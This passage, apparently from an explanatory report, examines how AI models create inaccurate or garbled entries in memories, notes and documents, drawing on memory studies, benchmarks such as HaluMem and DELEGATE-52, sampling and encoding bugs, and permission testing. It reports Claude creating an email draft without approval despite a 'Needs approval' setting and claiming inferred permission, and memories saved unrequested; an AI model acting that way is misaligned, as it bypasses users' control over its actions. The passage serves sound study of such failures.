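The example comes from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people who had obtained their data from OpenAI and donated it. The histories of 65 participants contained a total of 2,050 memory entries. Dash and colleagues searched the messages that triggered these entries for expressions such as "remember", "save" and "add to memory", and found a request in 84 cases, about 4%. ChatGPT had created the rest without a detected request.

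An unrequested entry can still be true. To measure how well the entries were supported, Dash and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o, compare each one with what the user had written. With the fullest context available, GPT-4o rated 77% of entries as directly stated, paraphrased or summarized. It rated 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported or contradicted. Even if every entry in the two lowest groups was unrequested, about nine in ten unrequested entries would still follow from something the user had said.

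Four percent of 2,050 is about 82 entries, or a little more than one for each of the 65 people. Since the percentage is rounded, the actual count could be from about 72 to 92.

The number of baseless entries may well be lower than that, because GPT-4o didn't see the files that users had uploaded. In one example, a user attached a file and asked for a cover letter, and ChatGPT stored the user's name. GPT-4o saw only the latest message, found no name there and chose the lowest rating, although the name probably came from the file. The ratings generally rose as GPT-4o saw more, from an average of 3.4 out of 5 with the latest message alone to 4.25 with the fullest context, so access to the files would probably have raised them further.

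The count of 82 may also be too low. The fullest context included the current conversation but only ChatGPT's saved memories of earlier ones. If one of those memories was false, it could count as support for a later entry that repeated it. The 82 also exclude entries that GPT-4o rated "weakly supported", such as the Nirvana one. Including them gives about 185 doubtful entries, nearly three per person. Two of the researchers checked 50 ratings by hand and agreed with GPT-4o about 94% of the time, but only ten of the 50 came from the lowest level.

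The paper's headline figure, that 84% of memories are directly grounded in what users wrote, is less useful here because it is based on how many of an entry's words also appear in the user's text. The request for bands similar to Nirvana contains "Nirvana", but the doubtful part of the entry is "likes".

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, repeated the count of requests with a larger and quite different group, examining 7,051 memory entries from 766 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They searched the message just before each entry for request words in English, Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu, allowing for misspellings, and classified 95.36% of the entries as automatic.

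Word searches like these can miss requests to remember something and can also count messages that aren't requests. "From now on, call me Sam" is a request to remember something, but it may not contain any of the listed words. "Store" was on both lists, so a user who mentioned a trip to the store could be counted as having asked for a memory. Both studies share these weaknesses, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. Still, the main result would change only if the searches had missed a very large number of requests.

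Zaman and Hoque studied health privacy and didn't rate whether the entries were accurate. They describe how ChatGPT turned passing complaints into lasting traits, with entries such as "User experiences a persistent dry cough". They had replaced identifying details in their examples, so these show the form of an entry better than its exact content. The form is a problem even if the entry was accurate on the day ChatGPT saved it, because a cough that lasted for two weeks in February still reads like a current condition in October.

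When the two researchers tried the feature, the "memory updated" notice didn't always appear. They also note that their data concerns ChatGPT's older memory system. OpenAI has since introduced one that combines information from many conversations in the background. This gives the software more evidence to check an inference against, but also more material to draw inferences from. The older figures can't show which effect is stronger.

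### The assistant's words saved as the user's

Software that extracts facts from a conversation can confuse the assistant's statements with the user's. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the assistant congratulates a user and says that her friends Linda and Mark supported her. The user thanks it and refers to "my friends Linda and Joseph", giving the right name without pointing out the mistake, as people often do. The memory software stores the assistant's wrong name, Mark.

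One of the entries that Dash and colleagues print may have arisen similarly. A user asked ChatGPT to give someone, apparently a character in a story, a more interesting occupation than travel writer. ChatGPT recorded the new occupation as creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. That job doesn't appear in the user's message, so it presumably came from ChatGPT's reply. The entry is accurate only if the user adopted that suggestion.

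HaluMem is a benchmark for memory software that developers add to their own assistants. Earlier benchmarks mostly tested such software with questions at the end of a long series of conversations, so a wrong answer could mean that the software had stored something false, failed to update an entry, or made a mistake while answering. HaluMem tests storage, updating and answering separately.

For extraction, Chen and colleagues compare the stored entries with an answer key. Recall is the share of the key's facts that the software stored. Accuracy is the average score of everything it stored, with half credit for a partly correct entry. They also plant false statements in the assistant's side of the conversation. The user neither confirms nor denies these statements, and Chen and colleagues measure the share that the software does not store. For updating, they count the changes that the software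 made correctly, made wrongly or missed. For answering, they count correct answers, false ones, and questions left unanswered because a memory was missing.

The main results for the shorter of the two sets of conversations are as follows, in percent:

| System | Recall | Accuracy | Planted errors left out | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
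| Mem0 | 42.9 | 60.9 | 56.8 | 25.5 | 0.5 | 74.0 | 53.0 | 19.2 |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3 | 61.9 | 55.7 | 24.5 | 0.3 | 75.2 | 54.7 | 19.3 |
| Memobase | 14.6 | 32.3 | 80.8 | 5.2 | 0.6 | 94.3 | 35.3 | 30.0 |
| MemOS | 74.1 | 59.6 | 44.9 | 62.1 | 0.4 | 37.5 | 67.2 | 15.2 |
| Supermemory | 41.5 | 60.8 | 51.8 | 16.4 | 1.2 | 82.5 | 54.1 | 22.2 |
| Zep | – | – | – | 47.3 | 0.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 | 21.9 |

Zep has no extraction scores because it doesn't let testers list what it stored from a conversation.

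Four of the five systems with extraction scores stored between 43% and 55% of the planted errors. Memobase stored a much smaller share, but mainly because it stored little of anything, missing about 85% of the true facts. MemOS stored the most facts and the most planted errors. The same trade-off appears in the longer conversations, which Chen and colleagues padded with irrelevant material. MemOS stored 71% of the planted errors in those conversations. Mem0 stored only 12%, but its total number of entries fell from 16,291 to 2,433.

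Mem0 was usually accurate when it stored a fact worth storing, and most of its errors were in extra entries that the answer key didn't call for. In the shorter set, 10,556 of its 16,291 entries matched something in the answer key, and these scored 86% for accuracy. The overall score was 61%, so the other 5,735 entries must have averaged only about 14%.

Chen and colleagues explain that the figures for wrong updates are low because the software often hadn't stored the older fact, so few updates got far enough to go wrong. The low figures therefore don't show that the software updates facts reliably. The false answers come partly from bad entries made at earlier stages, since the software draws on what it has stored.

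These numbers may differ from everyday error rates for several reasons. The 20 users are fictional, Chen and colleagues generated their conversations, and GPT-4o did the grading. Human reviewers spot-checked the material and found it about 96% correct, so the answer key contains a few errors. Some of the researchers work for MemTensor, the company behind MemOS, which has the best score in several columns. The results are also about a year old, and this kind of software changes quickly.

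A score of 57% on the planted errors means that Mem0 stored 43% of the false statements that the assistant made and the user let pass. How often this produces a false memory in real use also depends on how many such statements occur in ordinary conversations. HaluMem doesn't measure that number, because the researchers chose how many false statements to plant.

### From memories to notes, calendars and databases

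The finding that about 96% of ChatGPT's memory entries were unrequested probably doesn't apply to apps. The memory feature saves things in the background by design, while an assistant usually writes to a notes app or calendar because the user asked it to, sometimes after an approval prompt. An assistant that works through an inbox by itself and updates a customer database as it goes would be more like the memory feature.

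The accuracy findings carry over better, but mainly to entries that the assistant composes. Summarizing a meeting is much like condensing a conversation into memories, and the assistant can make the same mistakes, such as turning "we might try March" into "launch in March" or crediting a client with something the salesperson said. For meeting notes, the 4% to 9% of entries that GPT-4o found unsupported or weakly supported is probably a better rough guide than HaluMem's accuracy scores, because it comes from real conversations. But a meeting note usually contains many statements, so the chance that at least one is wrong could be considerably higher. Even 4% seems too high an estimate for a dictated shopping list, where the assistant mostly copies.

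Calendars and databases consist mostly of short fields, so guessed values and mixed-up records are likely to matter more there than misread conversations. But an assistant can still misread a tentative plan as a definite one. If a friend writes "Thursday could work" and the assistant creates an event for Thursday, it has made the same kind of unsupported inference as turning "bands like Nirvana" into "likes Nirvana", and the event looks the same in the calendar as one both people agreed on.

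## How garbled text gets stored

An entry can be garbled even if the assistant made nothing up. Suppose the aunt's soup recipe begins "Sauté the onion", but the page in the notes app reads "SautÃ© the onion". The user's instruction was correct, but something damaged one letter on the way to the app. This can happen while the model generates the text, when software packs it into a tool call, when the connector passes it on, or inside the app. If the fault occurred during generation, an undamaged version never existed. A later fault often leaves a good copy in the conversation, which lasts as long as the user keeps the conversation.

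### Faults while the model generates text

For each new token, a model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model draws one at random using those probabilities. After "Simmer for 25", nearly all the probability goes to "minutes", but tens of thousands of other tokens, including Thai syllables and scraps of program code, share the rest. If their combined probability were one in a thousand at every step, a 500-token note would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one of them, though most would just be odd words. A common safeguard is top-p sampling, in which the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999, and discards the others.

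This cutoff doesn't help if a fault makes the wrong token look likely. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) describes such a fault, which began on August 25, 2025, after a configuration mistake on servers that use Google's TPU chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, which put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies and syntax errors into code. The fault affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2. Anthropic doesn't say what share of replies contained stray characters.

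A third bug, discovered the same month, had nearly the opposite effect. Parts of the calculation used numbers of different precision and could give different results for which token was most probable, and a shortcut for finding the top candidates sometimes dropped the most probable token altogether. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and thinks it probably also affected some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests. This may be the worse fault for stored entries, because a Thai word in a recipe is obvious, but if the token for "25" is dropped, its replacement could well be another sensible number.

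Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a reply with one stray word can still solve the test problem. Privacy controls limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and the complaints seemed to contradict one another. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. Rolling back the faulty software stopped new damage, but it couldn't repair notes that Claude had already saved.

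OpenAI had a similar problem with its coding agent, Codex. Some replies changed language partway through. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) traces this to a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model's choice of tokens so that the output fits a required format. The bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions. In Tibo's example, an English explanation of some code switches to Korean for its last sentence, which continues the technical advice sensibly and is still usable to someone who reads Korean.

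Other faults also destroy the content. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) attributes a day of nonsensical replies to a calculation that picked slightly wrong tokens on certain graphics chips. Models can get stuck repeating a phrase, because each repetition makes the next more likely. Android Central's *Gemini starts spouting nonsense on the web and Android* includes an answer that degenerated into "Not Cauchy, Cauchy, Cauchy", repeating a mathematical term. Asking Gemini again usually fixed the problem.

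Stray text also gets into tool calls. In *Chinese gambling characters in Codex CLI message and code output?*, Ryan_Rosztoczy1 reports finding Chinese gambling text in Codex's messages and in a file Codex had written to. The user noticed it only because OpenAI flagged a reply, and saw it again while reverting the file. Another person in the same 2026 thread got an endless loop of such text when GPT-5.2-Chat should have called a tool, and had to restart the server. Someone else suspects that spam from illegal lottery sites got into the training data, which is plausible but unconfirmed. *Codex Automations leak heartbeat metadata and generate unrelated Chinese text* describes similar output from scheduled runs, when the user may not be watching.

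A badly damaged tool call probably won't run. edhiblemeer's *Claude Code (Opus 4.8) Silently Corrupts All Tool Calls* describes long sessions in which the tags that open a call turned into words such as "count" and "court". The model then imitated its earlier damaged calls, so the fault persisted. This would probably leave an entry missing, which is easier to notice than a garbled entry if the user looks for it.

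### Escaping, markup and truncation

The soup recipe went to Notion as a string in JSON, a format in which some characters have special meanings. A quotation mark ends the string, and a real line break isn't allowed inside it. The sender has to escape them, writing `\"` for a quotation mark and `\n` for a line break, and the receiving program turns them back. If the sender escapes the text twice and the receiver reverses this only once, the note shows `\n` wherever a new line should begin. JSON also allows `\u00e9` for "é", so if some step strips the backslash, the recipe begins "Sautu00e9 the onion". Web pages use different codes, and "salt & pepper" can turn into "salt &amp;amp; pepper" in the same way. This damage can usually be repaired because each code still identifies the character it stands for.

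Formatting marks cause trouble without any error. Notion turns `## Ingredients` into a heading, but an app that expects plain text stores the two number signs. Most people would find that untidy but could still read the recipe. The marks matter more in a spreadsheet, where a cell containing `**1500**` holds text instead of a number, so a sum over the column will usually skip it.

Text can be cut off when the model reaches its maximum output length, or when a field in the app is too short. A tool call that breaks off in the middle normally lacks its closing quotation mark and brackets, so the receiving program rejects it. The risk is greater when software adds the missing brackets or an app shortens the text to fit, because the incomplete text is then saved. A reader can tell that a recipe ending in "Simmer for" is incomplete, but may not notice that the lemon juice is missing if the text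 ends with "Simmer for 25 minutes."

### One letter in the wrong encoding

Computers store text as bytes, each usually written as two hexadecimal digits, and an encoding determines which bytes stand for which character. UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, uses one byte for each unaccented English letter, digit, space and basic punctuation mark, and two to four for other characters. It stores "é" as C3 A9. Windows-1252, an older encoding for Western European languages, uses one byte per character, and in it C3 stands for "Ã" and A9 for "©". A program that reads UTF-8 text as Windows-1252 therefore turns "é" into "Ã©". If it saves those two characters as UTF-8, they take up four bytes, and reading those bytes as Windows-1252 again produces four characters.

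| Stage | Bytes in the store | What a UTF-8 app displays |
|---|---|---|
| Original | C3 A9 | é |
| After one wrong reading | C3 83 C2 A9 | Ã© |
| After two | C3 83 C6 92 C3 82 C2 A9 | ÃƒÂ© |

To undo one pass, a program encodes "Ã©" as Windows-1252, which gives C3 A9 again, and reads those bytes as UTF-8. It repeats this for each additional pass. This works only if every byte has survived, and Windows-1252 leaves five byte values undefined. TamerineSky (2026) corrected 251 file operations in one assistant program that defaulted to Windows-1252 when it ran on Windows. One symptom was an error about the byte 8D, which is the second byte of "Í" in UTF-8, for example. A file containing "Í" could therefore stop the program with an error, while a file whose only accented letter was "é" would be read without an error but garbled.

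Reading Windows-1252 text as UTF-8 is more likely to destroy a character than the reverse. Microsoft (2024) gives the example of a pound sign, which is A3 in Windows-1252 and C2 A3 in UTF-8. A3 alone is not valid UTF-8, so GitHub, a site for sharing code, displays the replacement character � instead. The file still contains A3 until a program saves the � in its place. After that, the entry no longer shows whether a price was in pounds, because � can stand for any unreadable byte.

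Saving a file in the wrong encoding can permanently replace characters with question marks. *Subject: StrReplace Tool Corrupting UTF-8 Characters*, a post on the code editor Cursor's forum, describes an edit that saved a whole file in Windows-1252. That encoding has no Korean, Japanese or Chinese characters, so they all became "?". Cursor's agent has also made the reverse mistake. A reply in *AI edits corrupt non-UTF-8 characters (€ symbol becomes ? in Windows-1252 files)* confirms that in version 2.4 the agent saved every file as UTF-8, whatever its original encoding, and mentions at least eight similar threads.

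Most of these reports concern code files on Windows computers. This kind of damage is probably rarer in notes apps, because connectors such as Notion's exchange JSON over the web, and the JSON standard requires UTF-8 for that. Damaged text can still reach an outside service if the assistant prepares it on the user's computer first. In *Agent `gh pr create --body-file` corrupts Unicode on Windows*, an agent saved a description of some code changes to a file and posted it to GitHub, where the punctuation arrived damaged. The post contains "¡ú" where arrows belong, which happens when "→" is stored in a common Chinese encoding and a program reads it as Western European text.

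### Characters cut in half

Even a program that uses the right encoding can damage a character by splitting it. The clearest example from a notes app is in Obsidian, which other programs can control by typed commands. In *CLI*, a bug report on Obsidian's forum, a user says they wrote a long note with Chinese characters this way and found � in the result, although the command reported success. A note of 7,950 bytes arrived intact in all three trials. One of 8,000 bytes had one damaged spot every time, and a document of about 22,000 bytes had two, always in the same places.

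The length of the folder path also mattered. The same 8,000 bytes arrived intact in the top folder but damaged in a subfolder whose path was about twenty characters longer. The user, who had Claude Code run the tests, suspects that Obsidian receives each command in blocks of about 8 KB and decodes every block separately. Most Chinese characters take three bytes. If a block ends after the first or second, neither part of the character is valid by itself, and the program substitutes �. In purely Chinese text, a cut at a random byte would fall inside a character two times out of three. It would almost never split the only "é" in a long English note, so a developer who tested only in English could easily miss the bug.

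On Windows, another user found that commands failed at about 4 KB. Truncating the text broke the JSON around it, and Obsidian crashed. The command line still returned a success code, so an assistant relying on that code would have told the user that the note was saved.

Edit tools can split characters too. According to *The replace_file_content tool corrupts the conversation*, a post on Google's developer forum, repeated edits to a long Japanese file landed in the wrong place and cut between the bytes of individual characters.

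Models can also produce incomplete characters themselves. Many have single bytes in their vocabulary, so they can write any character but can also start one and never finish it. In *UTF-8 Plumbing*, Firestone, Ugare and colleagues (2025) proved that a vocabulary containing such fragments can always produce invalid text. They also proved that decoding the output piece by piece can give a different result from decoding it all at once. The Obsidian user suspects this kind of decoding error. Chat software may decode in pieces so that it can display a reply while the model is still generating it.

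In *Beyond Perplexity*, Moon, Oba and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. Its ability to predict text levelled off after 2.1 billion tokens of training, but it did not write UTF-8 reliably until 4.2 billion, and it had more trouble with rare characters than common ones. Commercial models train on far more text, so their remaining UTF-8 errors probably involve mostly rare characters.

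### Reported cases in coding assistants

Nobody seems to have measured how often consumer apps end up with garbled entries. The closest figures come from *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), which collected 16,586 issues from the public bug trackers of 13 coding models and tools. Three language models picked out 789 by vote that seemed to describe real safety failures in ordinary use, and three people read those and confirmed 547. Ten of the 547, or just under 2%, involved data corruption, which Al Hasan and Biswas define as damage that breaks an application without deleting its data. Destructive operations, such as deleting working code, occurred in 134.

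Al Hasan and Biswas's example of data corruption is a bug in Claude Code's write tool, which turned box-drawing characters, the lines that programmers use for tables in plain text, into null bytes. They describe the tool as "stripping high bytes", which is consistent with how the characters are numbered. The horizontal line "─" is character number 2500 in hexadecimal, and a program that keeps only the last two digits stores 00, a null byte. Many other characters have numbers ending in 00, so the damaged file doesn't show which one was there.

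The figure of ten could be too high or too low. Some of the ten may have nothing to do with characters. But Al Hasan and Biswas left out bugs without operational impact, and they excluded six agent frameworks because those frameworks' trackers contained mostly tool-level problems, which would include many encoding faults. People are also more likely to report a deleted project than a garbled accented letter. Because the study covers only failures, it can't show how often writes fail.

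### Damage that a program can find

A program can recognize some garbling without understanding the text. Null bytes and invalid UTF-8 don't belong in a note, and � rarely does. "Ã©" is nearly as reliable a sign, except in notes about encodings. The program can also search for one phrase repeated forty times, or for a script the user doesn't usually write in, though the second search would also flag a Japanese learner's vocabulary list. Question marks that replaced lost characters are harder to detect, because people also type question marks themselves.

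Other damage looks like normal writing. In *Unicode on Windows is glitching*, dimskraft describes how Cursor's agent read a UTF-8 file in the Windows encoding for Cyrillic, so a long dash reached the model as three unrelated characters. When the agent edited that line, it saved a plain hyphen instead of the dash. It is unclear whether the model or the write tool made the substitution. Text the agent didn't rewrite stayed correct, which made the change easy to miss. The hyphen does little harm in a sentence, but between the word "Balance" and a number, it could be mistaken for a minus sign.

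A search for damaged characters also won't find a "20" that the model wrote because the token for "25" had dropped out, or a recipe that looks complete but stops before the lemon juice.

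## How editing damages content that was already there

Suppose the user decides that the lentil soup has too much cumin and asks the assistant to change "2 tsp" to "1 tsp". Only one character has to change, but if the assistant saves the edit by rewriting the whole page, it also has to regenerate the lines for the 300 grams of lentils, the litre and a half of stock and the lemon juice. The old page is part of its input, so an exact copy is by far the most likely result, but it isn't guaranteed.

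Even a tiny error rate can damage a long document. If a model copied each token correctly 99.99% of the time, and its errors were independent, a 300-token recipe would come through a rewrite unchanged about 97% of the time, but a 10,000-token document would do so only about 37% of the time.

Some changes are attempts at improvement. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions and asked models to fix them, so they knew the smallest possible repair, which was a single token in half the cases. One bug needed a one-line correction, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, and its version passed the same tests as the short fix. On average, the models' working repairs changed about 20% more of the function than necessary. When they also told the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible", the excess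 fell to about 13%, and slightly more of the repairs worked. Extra code that passes its tests may do little harm, but a recipe has no tests to catch a model changing the amount of stock to improve the dish.

### Rewriting, replacing and running code

With a search-and-replace tool, such as Notion's `update_content`, the model writes only the old cumin line and its replacement, so the lentils are safe.

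The model can also make the edit by writing a short program. This suits changes that follow a rule, such as multiplying every quantity by 1.5, and the program copies everything else exactly. But a faulty rule changes everything it matches. If a program lengthens the simmering time by replacing every "25" with "30", it also changes 250 grams to 300 grams.

Search-and-replace can fail when the quoted passage occurs more than once. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) converted 97 known, correct edits into several formats, so the models' skill didn't affect the comparison. Search-and-replace failed on 11 of them, always because the quoted text matched several places. Unified diff, a format that locates changes by line number, handled all 97, but it is harder for a model to write. *Diff-XYZ* (2025) notes that search-and-replace doesn't require the model to predict line numbers. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026)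 found that a format resembling unified diff made edits considerably less accurate, and attributed this to the unchanged lines that the model has to include around each change.

By default, Notion rejects an edit if the text to be replaced appears more than once, but a tool that changed the first match could put the right text in the wrong place and report success.

A targeted edit can also change too little. If the user switches from red lentils to green ones, replacing one word in the ingredient list leaves "Simmer for 25 minutes" in the method, although green lentils usually take longer. *EditPropBench* (2026) tested this by changing one fact in a scientific manuscript and checking whether the editor also updated the statements that depended on it. Even the strongest system missed roughly 30% of the statements whose dependence was only implied or loosely worded. A model that rewrites the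 whole page can fix such statements, but it may also damage the rest of the content.

### Ten round trips in DELEGATE-52

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduces DELEGATE-52, a benchmark for measuring how much damage builds up over repeated edits. It has 310 work environments in 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and textile patterns. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks don't require.

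Laban and colleagues used pairs of edits that cancel out, which avoided the great deal of expert work needed to write an answer key for every edited document. In one environment, the model has to split the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit, into separate files by expense category. In a new session, it has to merge the files into one ledger in date order. The model is not told in either session that one edit reverses the other. A perfect model would end up with the original ledger.

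Suppose the ledger contains a payment of $48 for pizza. If the model leaves it out while splitting the file, the merge can't bring it back. If the model writes $84, the merge will most likely keep the $84. But if the model puts the payment in the travel file by mistake, the merge may well return it to its old place, and the final ledger won't show the mistake. The method can therefore miss errors in the first edit, and it doesn't show which of the two edits caused an error in the final ledger.

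For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and compares them with the original's. For recipes, ingredients and steps each count for 40% of the score and tips for 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score sharply, but writing 0.2 kilograms instead of 200 grams doesn't affect it. The reconstruction score after *k* interactions is

RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*<sub>*k*/2</sub>)

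where *s* is the original document, *ŝ*<sub>*k*/2</sub> is the version after *k*/2 round trips, and sim is the field's comparison program. It gives a value from 0 to 1, which the paper reports as a percentage. A score of 80 doesn't mean that exactly a fifth of the words are wrong, because some parts count for more than others.

The main experiment chained ten round trips, or 20 interactions. If an environment had fewer than ten pairs, some were repeated. The table shows six of the 19 models, and its last column gives the share of runs in which at least one round trip lowered the score by 10 points or more.

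| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The three best models lost about 25 points on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50. The results varied widely by field. Seventeen models lost almost nothing on the Python tasks, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, had a final score of 98 or more in only 11 of the 52 fields.

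Longer documents were damaged more. In a separate test with GPT 5.4, documents of about 1,000 tokens scored 91.4 after 20 interactions, while documents of about 10,000 tokens scored 59.9. The gap was much smaller after the first round trip, at 97.3 against 90.1. This test used only five fields, and the scores for the sizes in between are somewhat uneven, but the overall direction is clear. When Laban and colleagues removed irrelevant documents, GPT 5.4's final score rose from 71.5 to 77.8. The damage also continued past 20 interactions, and GPT 5.4's score was down to 58.7 after 100.

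The stronger models mostly altered content rather than deleting it. Laban and colleagues counted elements such as ingredients or ledger entries before and after each round trip, and attributed any shortfall to deletion and the rest of the loss to alteration. Deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. This method can undercount deletion, because if a model drops one ingredient and invents another, the total stays the same and the whole loss counts as alteration. But when Laban and colleagues labelled failures by type, deletion still accounted for only 28% to 43%, depending on the model.

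Wrong amounts are harder to notice than missing entries because the page still looks the right length. Another model may miss them too. Laban and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 to rate how well pairs of documents matched in meaning. For versions of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the reconstruction scores. Models used as judges tended to overrate damaged documents that looked similar to the originals.

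### A few large failures

Most runs lost points in large drops, although Gemini 3.1 Pro's final score of 80.9 is about what a steady 1% loss in each of 20 interactions would produce. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure. Such failures caused 86% of Gemini's total loss and 81% of GPT 5.4's, and the share was even higher for many weaker models. In the other round trips, the documents often came back almost unchanged.

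Averaged over all runs, Gemini lost 19.2 points to critical failures and about 3 to smaller errors. (These add up to more than the net loss of 19.1 because scores sometimes recovered a little.) Only 38% of runs had a critical failure, so those runs must have lost about 50 points each to such failures. The other runs lost very little. A user who gives Gemini one document is therefore likely to get it back either nearly intact or badly damaged, and the average score of 80.9 describes neither outcome well.

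Some of the large drops may be less serious than they appear. A syntax error can make much of a file unreadable to the scoring program even though a person could still make sense of it and would probably notice that it looked broken. Laban and colleagues inspected very low scores during development and made the programs more tolerant of minor formatting differences, so syntax errors probably explain only part of the effect.

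An early check can be badly misleading because the damage comes in rare, large failures rather than steady 1% steps. Gemini had a critical failure in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs, and about a third of the runs that passed had one later. For GPT 5.4, nearly half of the runs that passed the first round trip had a critical failure later. A short trial is also a poor way to choose a model. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after one round trip, but Kimi finished almost 16 points ahead.

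Checking a few documents out of many has the same problem. If 38% of a user's documents have suffered a critical failure, there is about a 24% chance that a random sample of three will include none of them, and the user may then wrongly conclude that the rest are fine.

Comparing the latest version of a document with the original works better, because the damage usually stays in the text. If half the entries in a long list are wrong, checking five at random will find at least one error about 97% of the time. But a failure can also ruin only one section, so the five entries should come from different parts of the document. The user also needs a copy from before the edits, which an app's version history may provide.

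### From a stress test to a notes app

The researchers later responded to discussion of their paper in Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. They describe DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and say production systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and field-specific tools. They stand by their measured loss of roughly 19% to 34% for strong models over 20 interactions.

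The models in the main experiment had no tools and wrote out every edited file in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with tools for reading, writing and deleting files and for running Python. All four did worse with tools than without them. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3 and GPT 4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4, even though the tools allowed them to leave irrelevant documents unopened. But none of the tools did search-and-replace. A model could have written a program to replace one passage, but GPT 5.4 used code alone in only 45% of cases and wrote the files directly in another 49%. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about an app like Notion, where the assistant can replace a single line without touching the others.

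*DocOps* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) shows how much an agent's tools can matter. It tested agents on 210 tasks with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, checking that the requested change was there and that certain other parts of the file had survived. GPT-5.5 passed 13.8% of the tasks with a fixed set of document functions, 52.4% when it could type commands in a terminal, and 67.1% in OpenAI's Codex with written guides to each file type. Connectors usually offer a fixed set of functions too, which is a little worrying. But the 13.8% score may partly reflect functions that this set lacked, and simple text notes are easier to edit than Office files.

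Jiang and colleagues list destructive editing among the three main kinds of failure in DocOps. Agents broke formulas and tables, or turned structured objects into plain text. In a spreadsheet, an edit could replace a formula with its current result, and the cell would look right until one of the numbers it depended on changed. A failed task doesn't necessarily mean damage, though, since the agent may just not have finished the job.

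Danjou, in *The Hidden Corruption Tax of AI Delegation*, argues that the AI's work should go through the same automatic checks that programmers already use for human-written code. This is sensible for code, and it could help with ledgers, where the two sides of each transaction have to balance. It would do less for a recipe, which has no such built-in check.

The many unusual file formats in the test don't seem to explain why the models struggled. When Laban and colleagues tested single round trips with GPT 5.2, science and engineering files averaged 97.3, while everyday documents, a group that includes calendars, averaged 89.9. The model handled repetitive, highly structured text better than ordinary prose, and people's notes are mostly prose.

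The difficulty of the edits is a better reason for caution. Every task in DELEGATE-52 requires a substantial transformation, such as reorganizing a ledger or converting its currency, because adding a paragraph would be too easy to reverse. Changing the amount of cumin is a much smaller job, and the soup recipe is far shorter than the documents in the benchmark. GPT 5.4 also did worse when the edits varied, finishing a smaller comparison at about 67, compared with about 87 when it repeated the same pair of edits ten times. Adding items to a shopping list every day is probably more like the repeated edits, while reorganizing a project document in different ways for several people is closer to the main experiment.

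The scores may also be somewhat too high, because a half-finished edit is easier to undo and so can earn a higher score than an attempt at the whole task. GPT 5.4 judged that the models had carried out only part of the instruction in 17% of 12,409 sampled editing steps.

All 19 models date from March 2026 or earlier, and no DELEGATE-52 scores seem to have been published for models from late 2026. GPT 4o scored 14.7 and GPT 5.4, from 16 months later, scored 71.5, so a loss of 20% to 30% is probably an overestimate for the best current models. But newer models don't always leave more of the original unchanged. When Zhu and colleagues gave 20 models the same one-line bug, some recent releases made larger changes than the models they had replaced. Across the full set of bugs, GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting made more than four times as much unnecessary change as Claude Opus 4.7.

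## Why bad entries stay unnoticed for months

The user won't discover the invented cumin in the soup recipe until they learn that the assistant wrote the page, open it, and recognize that the amount is wrong. They then still have to connect the mistake to the assistant. A user who assumes they typed it themselves will correct that recipe but won't check the other forty that the assistant saved.

### Writes without a prompt

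An approval prompt at least alerts the user before a write, but it doesn't always appear. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked before every action that had a permission setting. Claude was less consistent. With the setting on "Needs approval", it created an email draft without asking, and the browser console showed that Claude's software had marked the call as needing no approval. When they asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their request. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, gave them no way to approve or deny its actions.

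Prompts have probably become rarer since those tests. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action in place of the user. In Claude Code, the check targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Writing a wrong cooking time into a recipe the user asked for doesn't look like any of these, so a similar check would probably allow it.

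### False reports of success

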